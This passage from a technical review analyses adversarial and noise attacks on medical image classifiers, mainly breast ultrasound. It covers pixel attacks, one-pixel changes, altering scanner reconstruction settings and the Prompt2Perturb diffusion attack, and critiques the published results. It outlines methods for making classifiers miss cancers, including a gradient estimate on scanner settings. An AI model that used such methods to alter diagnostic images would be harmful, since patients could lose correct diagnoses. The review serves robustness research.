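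Yu and colleagues describe BUSGen as publicly available and offer an online demonstration. A demonstration alone would not be enough for a white-box attack, which needs the model's parameters. Even with the parameters, Prompt2Perturb could not use BUSGen without redesign, because BUSGen works on pixels instead of latents and takes no text. Its designers chose pixels to preserve fine structures, and its inputs are the pathology label, the lesion's position and the scanner type.

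Other groups have adapted Stable Diffusion itself. *Ultrasound Image Generation using Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) fine-tuned it on BUSI with prompts such as "Ultrasound image of a malignant breast". The generated benign tumours were round and black and the malignant ones irregular, much as in the training images. The model also learned flaws in the dataset, so some generated images contained the white measurement lines and writing found in BUSI.

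Generators that give users more control followed the same year. *Clinical Prior-Guided Tumor Generation for Breast Ultrasound with Cross Domain Adaptation* (Pan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes one that lets users set a tumour's size and shape and add a text description. A reviewer noted that it builds on pretrained Stable Diffusion. *Breast Ultrasound Tumor Generation via Mask Generator and Text-Guided Network* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system that combines text with tumour outlines.

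In *Hybrid Diffusion Model for Breast Ultrasound Image Augmentation*, Abir, Jennifer and colleagues (2026) started from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the BUSI dataset. They added textual inversion, which learns a new embedding for a concept from example images, and a second pass that refines each generated image. Together, these lowered FID from 45.97 to 33.29. Medghalchi and colleagues had dismissed textual inversion as uninformative in medicine because the embeddings it learns often lie far from those of real words. The lower FID casts some doubt on that, but it does not separate the effect of textual inversion from that of the refinement.

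BUSI was already public in 2024 and Stable Diffusion could be fine-tuned, so finished medical generators were scarcer than the means to make them. The narrower claim that Prompt2Perturb works without a medical generator still holds. By the noise calculation, the generator receives 97.5% of the original signal, so it can return a convincing scan without having learned much about breast anatomy.

Medghalchi and colleagues tested only one other diffusion-based attack, Diff-PGD, and ran it with its settings for ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. The mismatch between those photographs and ultrasound images may explain some of the noise pattern they saw in its output. A version built on an ultrasound generator might have produced cleaner images.

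## Experiments with pixel changes and image noise

Researchers fooled breast ultrasound classifiers with small pixel changes well before anyone used an image generator to attack one. Attacks that compute these changes measure worst-case error, which is how badly a classifier can fail within a given limit on the changes. Tests with random noise measure how often the classifier fails without a deliberate attack.

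### An undefended network under attack

In *MIRST-DM*, Sun, Xian and colleagues (2022) combined BUSI with BUSIS, another public collection, to get 1,190 breast ultrasound images (726 benign and 464 malignant). They fine-tuned ResNet-50 using five-fold cross-validation, testing on each fifth of the images in turn. They ran white-box attacks with a budget of 5/255 on two undefended versions, one pretrained to name objects in everyday photographs and the other pretrained with SimCLR, which teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same photograph.

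| Attack | F1, standard start | Sensitivity, standard start | F1, SimCLR start | Sensitivity, SimCLR start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.798 | 0.786 | 0.831 | 0.827 |
| FGSM | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.231 | 0.284 |
| PGD | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Without an attack, the standard version of the network found 79% of the cancers. It found less than 2% under FGSM and none under PGD or Carlini-Wagner. The SimCLR version found 28% under FGSM but also none under the other two attacks. If FGSM had been the only attack tested, SimCLR would have appeared to make the network considerably more robust.

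Sun and colleagues hid every cancer from the classifier without using the full pixel change allowed. They used a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that keeps the penalty on the logits but has the same pixel limit as PGD. It took at most ten steps of 0.001, so it could change no pixel in the original scan by more than 0.01, or about 2.6 of 255 grey levels.

F1 and sensitivity both ignore the benign images that a network classifies correctly, so the zeros do not show how many false alarms the attacks caused. For FGSM on the standard version, an F1 of 0.014 and a sensitivity of 0.017 imply a precision of about 0.012. At that precision, the network would have flagged about 8 cancers and about 650 benign lesions, roughly nine in ten of the benign images. This estimate is rough because Sun and colleagues rounded their values and averaged them over the five folds.

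Newer tests give much the same result as this four-year-old experiment. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports results for AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, at 4/255. Its test sets include BreastMNIST, a version of BUSI that merges the normal and benign classes and usually comes as 28 × 28 thumbnails. Networks without adversarial training scored a balanced accuracy of 0% on it. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers in each class, so the networks got essentially every image wrong, including those without cancer.

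*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) tests four compact networks on BreastMNIST against FGSM and ten-step PGD, at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Their average scores were between 0.07 and 0.11, which is very poor on any common measure. These networks were not pretrained on photographs, so fine-tuning cannot be the only cause of the weakness. BreastMNIST's thumbnails are an imperfect substitute for clinical scans, and the images in the Sun experiment are closer to what a real classifier would receive.

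An attack can also change the explanation for a diagnosis without changing the diagnosis itself. Rasaee (2021), in *Explainable AI and susceptibility to adversarial attacks*, targeted the heat maps that show which parts of a breast scan most influenced the classifier. Nearly invisible changes to the scan moved the highlighted area, sometimes changing the predicted class as well. Such a map could mislead a doctor who uses it to choose a biopsy site, even when the classifier's diagnosis is right.

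### Random changes of the same size

Random noise as faint as these attacks does little harm. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes attacks on classifiers of radiological images, including brain MRI scans, with budgets of 0.001 to 0.01. PGD and BIM, a similar method without PGD's random starting point, changed 93% to 100% of the correct predictions. Adding small random noise after the attack often restored the original prediction, and the same noise barely affected predictions on clean images. The restoration is less impressive than it looks because the attack stopped as soon as the class changed, which left each image just across the decision boundary, where random noise can easily push it back.

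In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) ran a one-step attack on a chest X-ray classifier that changed each pixel by at most 0.021, about five grey levels. Accuracy on 150 images fell from 89.3% to 62.0%. They argue that ordinary noise from scanner calibration, JPEG compression and transmission faults changes images by a similar amount, so classifiers in clinics may already be failing in this way.

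That conclusion does not follow, because random changes can do far less damage than an attack of the same size, as in the earlier linear example. A test with random noise at 0.021 would have settled the matter for their classifier, but Gabriel and Yusuf did not run one.

The blurring experiment is more relevant to ordinary image quality. Smoothing the attacked images was meant to remove the attack, but it lowered accuracy further, from 61.3% to 34.7%. That is close to the 33.3% expected from guessing among three equally common classes. The blur probably erased detail that the classifier needed, but its separate effect is uncertain without a test on blurred clean images.

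### Ordinary noise and missed cancers

Visible noise can seriously harm a classifier's performance. In *A Noise-Aware Robustness Evaluation Framework for Breast Cancer Classification in Ultrasound Imaging*, Arriz-Jorquiera, Bakht and colleagues (2026) compared a small custom network with Inception V3, a larger network pretrained on photographs. They added three types of noise at three strengths to images from BUSI, which has three classes. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel, Poisson noise varies with brightness, and speckle noise imitates the grain of ultrasound.

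On clean images, Inception V3 was 91% accurate and found 83% of the malignant cases, while the small network was 72% accurate and found 49%. At the highest noise level, Gaussian noise lowered the small network's accuracy by about 26 percentage points, and Poisson noise lowered Inception V3's by about 32. Speckle lowered accuracy less, but severe speckle still reduced the share of cancers found.

The two networks also made opposite kinds of errors. As noise increased, Inception V3 classified more malignant lesions as benign. The small network sometimes detected more cancers under heavy Gaussian or Poisson noise, but only because it classified more lesions as malignant, including benign ones. Noise may cause these errors by making the whole image grainier. Its random changes cancel out in the average brightness but not in the texture, and a network may associate coarse texture with one class.

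Training on noisy images improved accuracy but sometimes reduced cancer detection. With severe Gaussian noise in both training and test images, the small network's accuracy rose from about 46% to 72%, yet both networks detected fewer malignant cases than before. This can happen because only 27% of BUSI images are malignant. A network that labeled every image benign would miss every cancer and still be 56% accurate.

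The absolute figures from this study warrant caution. Arriz-Jorquiera and colleagues also fed the networks BUSI's lesion masks, which are white silhouettes on a black background, and counted them as separate samples. They did not keep each scan and its mask together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so a network could learn a lesion's outline from the mask in training and then be tested on the matching scan. The masks also lack speckle and internal texture, so accuracy on the combined set does not measure accuracy on scans alone.

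Jiang, Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem in an earlier experiment, *Noise-robustness test for ultrasound breast nodule neural network models as medical devices* (2023), by testing on another hospital's images. They trained nine networks on 8,617 scans from a hospital in Ningbo, China, and tested them on noisy versions of BUSI. Three networks classified lesions, three outlined them and three located them. Accuracy fell by about 5% to 40%, depending on the network and the noise, and two types of noise together reduced it more than one. DenseNet was the most robust classifier. The training labels came from a vote among three sonographers on how suspicious each lesion looked, not from biopsy results.

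*A synergistic framework integrating global context and structural features* reports much smaller losses than the 40% that Jiang and colleagues found. Its network locates breast lesions, and its mean average precision, a score for finding and placing them correctly, dropped by at most 1.47% under Gaussian noise, speckle or blur. The two results do not contradict each other, because experimenters choose how much noise to add and no agreed scale links their settings to clinical image quality.

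Onjun, Sritarapipat and Kaennakham (2026), in *Wavelet-Enhanced CNN for Breast Ultrasound Classification Under Speckle Noise*, ran 108 experiments at three simulated speckle levels to compare ways of summarising neighbouring values inside a network. Programs commonly simulate speckle by multiplying each pixel of a finished image by a random number, but that image already contains real speckle. Real speckle forms in the echoes, before the scanner compresses them into grey levels, and its grains spread over several pixels. A network that tolerates simulated speckle may therefore still fail on scans from an unfamiliar machine.

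### A single changed pixel

In *One Pixel Can Change the Diagnosis*, Huang, Sahel and colleagues (2025) allowed only one pixel per image to change, by any amount. They trained ResNet-50 on BUSI and ran the One Pixel Attack, which searches for a pixel position and value that make the classifier err. The attack fooled the network on 17 test images that it had previously classified correctly. They also set a single pixel to black, to imitate a device fault, and this fooled the network on 29. If they tested on a fifth of BUSI's 780 images, a common choice, these counts are 11% and 19% of 156 images.

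Oddly, a black pixel did more harm than the One Pixel Attack. The attack's possible changes include setting a pixel to black, so a complete search would find at least the 29 images on which the black pixel succeeded. The attack samples candidates instead of trying them all, and it evidently missed many, so its 17 successes underestimate the worst case.

Huang and colleagues mapped which pixel positions changed the prediction, so they apparently blackened many pixels in each image, one at a time, and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. A dead pixel in a real device stays in one place and would probably affect far fewer scans, so the figure of 29 doesn't measure how often ordinary faults would change a prediction either.

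The researchers estimated the network's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much its answers vary. Average uncertainty rose after both types of change, whether or not the prediction flipped. Images whose predictions flipped had higher uncertainty than the others even before the change, which suggests that they already lay close to the decision boundary. That fits, because changing one pixel in tens of thousands can usually move a score only slightly.

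A hospital could use this pattern to send uncertain cases to a doctor. This safeguard would miss some errors, because in some small regions of the images, a black pixel both flipped the prediction to a wrong answer and lowered the uncertainty.

### Lesion outlines under attack

Many systems outline the lesion before they classify it, so an attack on the outline can cause errors in later steps. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Segmentation Methods Against Adversarial Attacks*, Ahmed, Loja and colleagues (2025) took five networks that outline breast lesions, trained each on clean scans, and then applied five attacks: FGSM, BIM, two forms of PGD, and Jitter. The two convolutional networks, UResNet and DeepLabV3, kept more of their accuracy than TransUnet, SAM and Efficient SAM, which use transformers. Convolutional networks build up their analysis of an image from small neighbourhoods, while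 transformers can relate distant parts of it directly.

Ahmed and colleagues scored the outlines by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and correct regions divided by the total area they cover. They reported IoU for the tumour, for the background and as a mean of both. The tumour score matters most because the mean can look like partial success even when the network misses the tumour completely. If a lesion fills 10% of the image and an attack makes the network outline nothing, tumour IoU is 0, but background IoU is 0.90 and the mean is 0.45.

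The ranking of the networks may not hold for classifiers. Gabriel and Yusuf cite comparisons of medical classifiers in which ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers, was more robust than older networks. The networks in the outlining benchmark also differ in size and pretraining, so transformers may not explain the difference in robustness.

### Are medical classifiers easier to attack?

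Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, argued that medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 for three tasks and attacked it with pixel changes of no more than 1/255.

| Task | Accuracy without attack | After FGSM | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease, retinal photographs | 91.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
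| Collapsed lung, chest X-rays | 94.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Melanoma, skin photographs | 87.6% | 30.0% | 0.4% |

Ma and colleagues noted that attacks on photograph classifiers often need pixel changes larger than 8/255. That figure comes from another group's experiments with targeted attacks, whereas Ma and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on two-class problems. They did not report the same attack on a photograph classifier. The gap between 1/255 and 8/255 may therefore be due more to the type of attack than to the images.

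One of their own results is also hard to reconcile with the claim. When they trained chest X-ray classifiers with two, three and four classes and attacked them with FGSM at 0.3/255, accuracy fell to 16%, 10% and 3%. If extra classes make an untargeted attack easier, a photograph classifier with a thousand classes should be even easier to attack. The two-class network was also weak before the attack. Its AUROC was only 0.61 despite 94% accuracy, probably because one class was much more common than the other.

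Ma and colleagues offered two explanations for the vulnerability. The first was that the abundant biological texture in medical images draws the network's attention to large areas unrelated to the diagnosis. They considered this only a partial answer, since photographs can have complex textures too. They gave more weight to the size of the networks. They argued that a network designed for a thousand kinds of object has far more parameters than a simple medical decision needs, and that this makes the loss rise steeply around each image. When they moved images in two adversarial directions to check this, the loss rose sharply around the medical images and stayed nearly flat around the photographs.

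A steep loss explains why small changes succeed, but it does not show that network size causes the steepness. Comparing small and large networks on the same images would test this directly. The compact networks' very low scores on BreastMNIST are evidence against size as the main cause, although even a compact network may be too large for a few hundred training images.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* points to a different cause. Medical images may contain faint patterns that predict the diagnosis but that a small change can overwrite. A network that learns these patterns is accurate on clean scans, but its accuracy drops sharply under attack. If this is right, a smaller network would remain vulnerable as long as it relied on the same patterns.

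Other results are mixed. *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) repeats the conclusion that medical classifiers are more vulnerable, but also cites a 2018 experiment in which attacks lowered their accuracy by at most 25%. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025), an undefended mammogram classifier stayed above 50% accuracy until ε reached 5, a value that is evidently not on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. The paper suggests that the images' high resolution, 1024 × 1024 pixels, was the reason.

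That reason conflicts with the argument that small changes add up, because such an image has 21 times as many pixels as a 224 × 224 image and gives an attacker more changes to combine. A weak attack could produce the same result. There is strong evidence that medical classifiers fail under tiny worst-case changes, but only weak evidence that they fail more easily than photograph classifiers.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks on medical images were easy to detect. They trained simple detectors on the network's internal responses, and the best ones separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 on all three tasks. On photographs, earlier detectors often scored below 0.80 against some attacks. The medical attacks were probably easier to detect because they changed large areas outside the lesion and produced internal responses unlike those to any normal scan. However,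 these attacks were not designed to avoid detection, and Ma and colleagues warned that an attack concentrated on the diseased region might be harder to spot.

### Changing how the scanner builds the image

An attack can alter an ultrasound image without adding noise to it. In *Adversarial attacks on deep learning models for fatty liver disease classification* (2020), Byra, Styczynski and colleagues left the recorded echoes unchanged and altered the settings used to turn them into an image. The experiment used liver images, but breast scanners build their images in a similar way.

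Echoes from deep tissue are weaker because sound fades as it travels, so the scanner amplifies them by an amount set by the attenuation coefficient β. The scanner then converts the echo strengths to decibels, a logarithmic scale, and maps a chosen range to grey levels. Echoes below the lower limit α_l appear black and those above the upper limit α_u appear white. Byra and colleagues started from β = 0.9 dB/(cm·MHz), α_l = 10 dB and α_u = 55 dB.

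The attack needed only the classifier's output. To find out how the loss J responds to β, it rebuilt the image with β slightly higher and slightly lower:

∂J/∂β ≈ ( J(β + δ) − J(β − δ) ) / 2δ.

The attack then moved β and the two limits by a fixed step each, in the direction that raised the loss. It repeated this until the classifier made an error or the settings reached the edge of an allowed range, which was 0.5 to 1.3 for β.

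The classifier was correct for 27 of 33 patients, and the attack made it misclassify 13 of those 27, or 48%. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 66%. The training data also appear to have included these patients' scans at the starting settings, so the network may have fitted those settings unusually closely.

In one successful case, β rose to 1.05 and α_l to 11.5, while α_u fell to 54.5. The probe worked at about 2.5 MHz, so the extra amplification is 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.375 dB per centimetre, or 3.75 dB at a depth of 10 cm if the correction counts the depth once. A mid-grey echo at that depth becomes about 19 grey levels brighter, while one next to the probe becomes 3 levels darker. The change at 10 cm is almost four times the 5/255 budget of Sun and colleagues, but it looks like a different brightness setting rather than added noise.

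The attack adjusts only three numbers, whereas PGD can change thousands of pixels. This helps explain why the attack succeeded on about half the cases, while PGD succeeds on nearly all. Its success rate is still a worst-case figure, because the settings were found by searching for ones that cause errors. Unlike a PGD pattern, these settings could occur by accident, since sonographers routinely adjust amplification and contrast. Byra and colleagues did not measure how often ordinary adjustments would cause an error.

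They suggested training classifiers on images reconstructed with many different settings, or on the raw echoes from before reconstruction. They also cited earlier work in which the reconstruction method affected a breast lesion classifier. It is uncertain how well such attacks transfer between scanners, because manufacturers process echoes differently. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* raises the same doubt about attacks that exploit speckle and texture, which it tested on images from a single institution.

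## Experiments with text-guided diffusion attacks

Medghalchi and colleagues tested Prompt2Perturb on breast ultrasound, and Pal and colleagues tested their version on chest X-rays. Both groups report that the attack misled classifiers and, on most measures, kept the images closer to the originals than the comparison attacks did. But some of the comparison attacks did so badly that they were probably not working properly.

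### Prompt2Perturb on three breast datasets

Medghalchi and colleagues tested three standard networks, DenseNet121, ResNet34 and the very compact SqueezeNet1.1, on each of the BUSI, BUS-BRA and UDIAT datasets. They used five-fold cross-validation, shrank every scan to 224 × 224 pixels, and attacked only the held-out images that a classifier had classified correctly. They compared Prompt2Perturb with three other white-box attacks, FGSM (ε = 0.05), PGD (ε = 0.03, 200 steps of 0.007) and Diff-PGD.

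| Dataset | Classifier | FGSM | PGD | Diff-PGD | Prompt2Perturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUSI | DenseNet121 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| BUSI | ResNet34 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| BUSI | SqueezeNet1.1 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| BUS-BRA | DenseNet121 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| BUS-BRA | ResNet34 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| BUS-BRA | SqueezeNet1.1 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
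| UDIAT | DenseNet121 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| UDIAT | ResNet34 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| UDIAT | SqueezeNet1.1 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Prompt2Perturb succeeded on 96% to 98% of the BUSI images, whichever classifier it attacked. Its success rate was lower on the other datasets, with a low of 74% against SqueezeNet on BUS-BRA. Diff-PGD had the higher success rate in eight of the nine pairings of dataset and classifier, although the paper's abstract describes Prompt2Perturb's altered images as more effective than those of existing attacks. Even FGSM, which takes a single step, beat Prompt2Perturb on UDIAT against DenseNet and ResNet. The more modest claim in the results section, that the success rates are comparable to Diff-PGD's, is fair.

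Diff-PGD fooled DenseNet and ResNet every time, but its success rate against SqueezeNet never exceeded 77%. On the two datasets other than BUSI, this may be because SqueezeNet failed to train in one of the five folds and predicted the same class for every image. No attack could then succeed on that fifth of the data, which would cap the success rate at about 80%. Results for each fold would be needed to check this. The explanation doesn't apply to BUSI, where Prompt2Perturb reached 96%.

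The paper does not report the classifiers' accuracy before the attack, so their accuracy afterward has to be estimated from an assumed starting value. If a classifier labels 85% of BUSI correctly, or 663 of the 780 images, and the attack corrects none of its existing errors, a success rate of 0.97 would leave 20 correct images, an accuracy of 2.6%. Diff-PGD's success rate of 0.74 against SqueezeNet would leave an accuracy of 22%, and PGD's 0.33 would leave 57%, about what a classifier would get by calling every image benign. The assumed starting accuracy hardly matters for the strongest attacks, since lowering it to 75% would still leave 2.3% at a success rate of 0.97.

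The paper also does not report missed cancers and false alarms separately. On BUS-BRA, 68% of the images are benign. If the classifier was equally accurate on both classes, a success rate of 0.74 could mean that the attack flipped every benign image and only about 20% of the cancers, or every cancer and 62% of the benign images. On BUSI, some successes may be benign lesions that the classifier relabelled as normal.

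Medghalchi and colleagues do not say whether they kept all of a patient's images in the same fold or removed BUSI's duplicates. Leakage between folds would inflate the accuracy before the attack. It could also make the classifiers more confident on the held-out images and so change how hard those images are to attack.

### Similarity to the original scans

The main advantage Medghalchi and colleagues claim over Diff-PGD is that their altered scans look more natural. Lower values are better for LPIPS and FID, and higher values are better for SSIM.

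| Dataset, classifier | LPIPS, Prompt2Perturb | LPIPS, Diff-PGD | SSIM, Prompt2Perturb | SSIM, Diff-PGD | FID, Prompt2Perturb | FID, Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUSI, DenseNet121 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 45.8 | 111.0 |
| BUSI, ResNet34 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 43.0 | 117.5 |
| BUSI, SqueezeNet1.1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 47.6 | 79.5 |
| BUS-BRA, DenseNet121 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 38.0 | 90.5 |
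| BUS-BRA, ResNet34 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 44.1 | 100.2 |
| BUS-BRA, SqueezeNet1.1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 58.6 | 89.5 |
| UDIAT, DenseNet121 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 27.2 | 81.3 |
| UDIAT, ResNet34 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 20.3 | 80.9 |
| UDIAT, SqueezeNet1.1 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 23.5 | 32.5 |

Prompt2Perturb had lower FID and LPIPS than Diff-PGD in all nine pairings, often by a factor of two or more, but Diff-PGD had higher SSIM in seven of the nine. The paper nevertheless describes Diff-PGD as occasionally and marginally ahead on SSIM, and concludes that Prompt2Perturb achieves greater structural similarity.

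SSIM, LPIPS and FID can disagree because Stable Diffusion's decoder replaces some of the real speckle with similar-looking grain, which lowers SSIM even when the texture looks right. LPIPS is less sensitive to these changes, and FID does not compare individual positions.

In the published figures, FGSM, PGD and Diff-PGD leave a visible noisy texture on the scans, while the Prompt2Perturb versions look smoother, which is consistent with Prompt2Perturb's better LPIPS and FID values. Medghalchi and colleagues also attacked training images that the classifier had labelled with high confidence. They observed that Diff-PGD's images got worse as the classifier's confidence rose, but they give no measurements for this.

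The kind of change Prompt2Perturb makes to an image is less clear. The abstract on the conference website describes it as low-frequency noise, meaning broad, gradual variation, while the final paper links the attack's timesteps to edges and fine texture. A frequency analysis of the difference between each original and its altered copy would resolve this.

The paper also uses t-SNE, which plots long lists of numbers as points on a flat map, to compare ResNet34's internal responses to clean and attacked scans. Points for the Prompt2Perturb scans are mixed in with those for clean scans, while many of the Diff-PGD points form separate groups. Medghalchi and colleagues take this as a sign that their images are hard to tell from clean ones. The map is weak evidence for that, because t-SNE can distort distances and the responses come from the network's last layer, where a successful attack is meant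 to make a malignant scan resemble a benign one. A better test would be to train a detector on responses from several layers, as Ma and colleagues did for other medical images.

### The PGD results are implausibly weak

PGD succeeded on only 33% to 57% of the BUSI images and 16% to 23% of the UDIAT images. Its budget of 0.03 allows each pixel to change by almost 8 of 255 grey levels. Sun and colleagues allowed a change of only 5 levels and reduced another breast ultrasound classifier's F1 score to zero. The two experiments used different classifiers and training, but these differences are probably not enough to explain so large a gap.

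FGSM's larger budget cannot explain the gap between FGSM and PGD either. Its limit of 0.05 allows 67% more change per pixel than PGD's 0.03, but on UDIAT with DenseNet, FGSM succeeded on 97% of images and PGD on 17%. PGD also ran for enough steps to use its full budget, since a pixel can reach its limit in five steps of 0.007 and the attack took 200.

PGD's FID on BUSI was also unexpectedly high, at 250 to 379 against 118 to 132 for FGSM. PGD changes each pixel less than FGSM does, so its images should be closer to the originals. The most likely explanation is a fault in how the experiment applied PGD. A common fault is a mismatch between the pixel scale the attack program is designed for and the rescaled values the classifier receives, which can damage the image without making the classifier more likely to err. The published settings are not detailed enough to confirm this.

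PGD's results are therefore weak evidence of how Prompt2Perturb compares with a well-run pixel-space attack. A fair comparison would run PGD at several budgets, starting well below 5/255, and find the smallest one that matches Prompt2Perturb's success rate. At that budget, PGD's images might be closer to the originals than Prompt2Perturb's. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, would have been another natural choice, but Medghalchi and colleagues did not include it.

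### Failures may count as zeros

Across the 36 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack, SSIM and success rate have a correlation of 0.94. This is unexpected because, according to Medghalchi and colleagues, the image measures cover only the scans that fooled the classifier, so SSIM should have little to do with how often an attack succeeds. For example, PGD against DenseNet on UDIAT has a success rate of 0.17 and an SSIM of 0.11, while FGSM, which has a larger budget, has a success rate of 0.97 and an SSIM of 0.77 on the same scans.

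This is what the numbers would look like if every failed attack had entered the average as a zero. That is an inference from the published tables, and it contradicts the paper's own description. If it is right, SSIM can never be higher than the success rate, because a single image scores at most 1. The rule holds in 33 of the 36 combinations and fails in these three:

- PGD against DenseNet on BUS-BRA, with an SSIM of 0.56 and a success rate of 0.43
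- FGSM against SqueezeNet on BUS-BRA, with 0.77 and 0.69
- PGD against SqueezeNet on UDIAT, with 0.19 and 0.16

These values could result if the program gave a fold an SSIM of 0 whenever an attack succeeded on none of its images, but they cannot result from scoring each failed image as 0.

A test with less noise favours the first explanation. When Medghalchi and colleagues lowered the timestep limit from 50 to 20, SSIM fell from 0.81 to 0.71, although less noise should keep the rebuilt scan closer to the original and so raise SSIM. The success rate also fell, from 0.97 to 0.83. Dividing each SSIM by its success rate, to undo the effect of the supposed zeros, gives 0.84 at a limit of 50 and 0.86 at 20, which is the expected order. Empty folds cannot explain the drop in SSIM, because the success rate could not reach 0.83 if one fold in five had no successes.

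Zeros would have the opposite effect on LPIPS, where 0 is a perfect score, and would make weak attacks look better. On UDIAT, PGD has a better LPIPS than Prompt2Perturb against DenseNet (0.07 against 0.12) and ResNet (0.10 against 0.15), but it had very few successes in either case. The same division removes both exceptions. Prompt2Perturb then has the lowest LPIPS in all nine pairings, 32% to 60% below Diff-PGD's, while Diff-PGD still leads on SSIM in seven of the nine. So even if the averages are wrong, Prompt2Perturb still does better than Diff-PGD on LPIPS, but not generally on SSIM.

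### FID from a few dozen images

FID needs thousands of images for a stable value, more than any of the three datasets has, and the measures seem to have been calculated within each fold and then averaged. A UDIAT fold has about 33 images. If the classifier gets 85% of them right, about 28 remain to attack, and a success rate of 0.16 gives four or five successful attacks.

With so few images, FID is usually too high, especially for the attack with the fewest successes. This probably inflates some of PGD's values. It matters less in the comparison with Diff-PGD on BUSI and BUS-BRA, at least for DenseNet and ResNet, because both attacks succeeded on nearly all the images there. The difference between about 43 and 117 on BUSI with ResNet is too large to be explained by sample size. The difference between 23.5 and 32.5 on UDIAT with SqueezeNet could be partly due to chance.

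FID also depends on the comparison set, which the paper does not specify. If the attacked images were compared with the originals of the same scans, an attack that changed nothing would score 0 regardless of the number of scans. This would help explain why Prompt2Perturb's lowest FID values are on UDIAT, the smallest dataset, even though the error should be largest there.

For the same reason, these values are not comparable with FID scores for image generators. Abir and colleagues got 45.97 on BUSI with a plain Stable Diffusion baseline that generates new scans. Prompt2Perturb's scores of 43 to 48 are almost the same, although it only edits existing scans and its images should be much closer to the originals. The two groups probably used different comparison sets and numbers of images.

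### Timestep limits and cost

Medghalchi and colleagues varied the timestep limit only on BUSI with ResNet34.

| Timestep limit | Success rate | LPIPS | SSIM | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 49.97 | 98 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 43.03 | 178 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 38.06 | 280 |

With a limit of 20, the text encoder has too little influence on the image, and the attack fails more often. Raising the limit from 50 to 100 produces no more successful attacks and takes 57% longer. FID improves, which is surprising because more noise should move the scans further from the originals. If the program does more work per iteration at the higher limit, as the timings suggest, it may have more candidates to choose from.

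They chose 50 as a compromise. The attack takes 178 seconds per image on a single V100 graphics card, so attacking the 663 BUSI images in the earlier example would take about 33 hours for one classifier. The time per image would not stop someone who wanted to alter a single patient's scan, but it is a serious obstacle to adversarial training, which repeatedly needs new adversarial examples as the classifier changes.

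### What the learned text contributes

The paper's ablation tests cover only the noise penalty in the loss and the timestep limit, so they do not show how much of the attack's success comes from the text rather than from the reconstruction and repeated tries.

Running the attack with the text encoder unchanged would separate these effects and show how much of the drop in SSIM comes from the encoder and decoder alone. If reconstruction without the attack already lowers SSIM to about 0.85, compression causes most of the visible difference on BUSI.

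A second control would change the text embedding at random, by the same amount as the attack. A high success rate would mean that almost any unusual embedding can mislead the classifier and the 500 rounds of optimisation add little. A third control would drop the text and optimise the latent directly, with the same generator, timesteps and number of tries. If this gave similar success rates and image measures, the text input would be only one of several ways to reach the same images.

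The claim that clinical terms in the prompt keep the scans realistic needs a separate test, such as replacing the prompt with an unrelated sentence.

### The attack on chest X-rays

Pal and colleagues ran two experiments, one on detecting atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and one on recognising 15 chest findings at once. They present the second as an advance on the breast experiments, which they call binary even though BUSI has three classes. Both experiments used a DenseNet, a ResNet and an EfficientNet as classifiers. They report AUROC, where a lower value means a stronger attack.

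| Task | Classifier | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Text-guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.499 | 0.453 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| Atelectasis | ResNet | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.745 | 0.689 | 0.565 |
| Atelectasis | EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.534 | 0.403 |
| 15 findings | DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.523 | 0.564 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| 15 findings | ResNet | 0.781 | 0.516 | 0.503 | 0.538 | 0.453 |
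| 15 findings | EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |

The diffusion attack gave the lowest AUROC in every row. Compared with the best pixel-space attack, its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the 15 findings and 0.06 to 0.13 lower on atelectasis.

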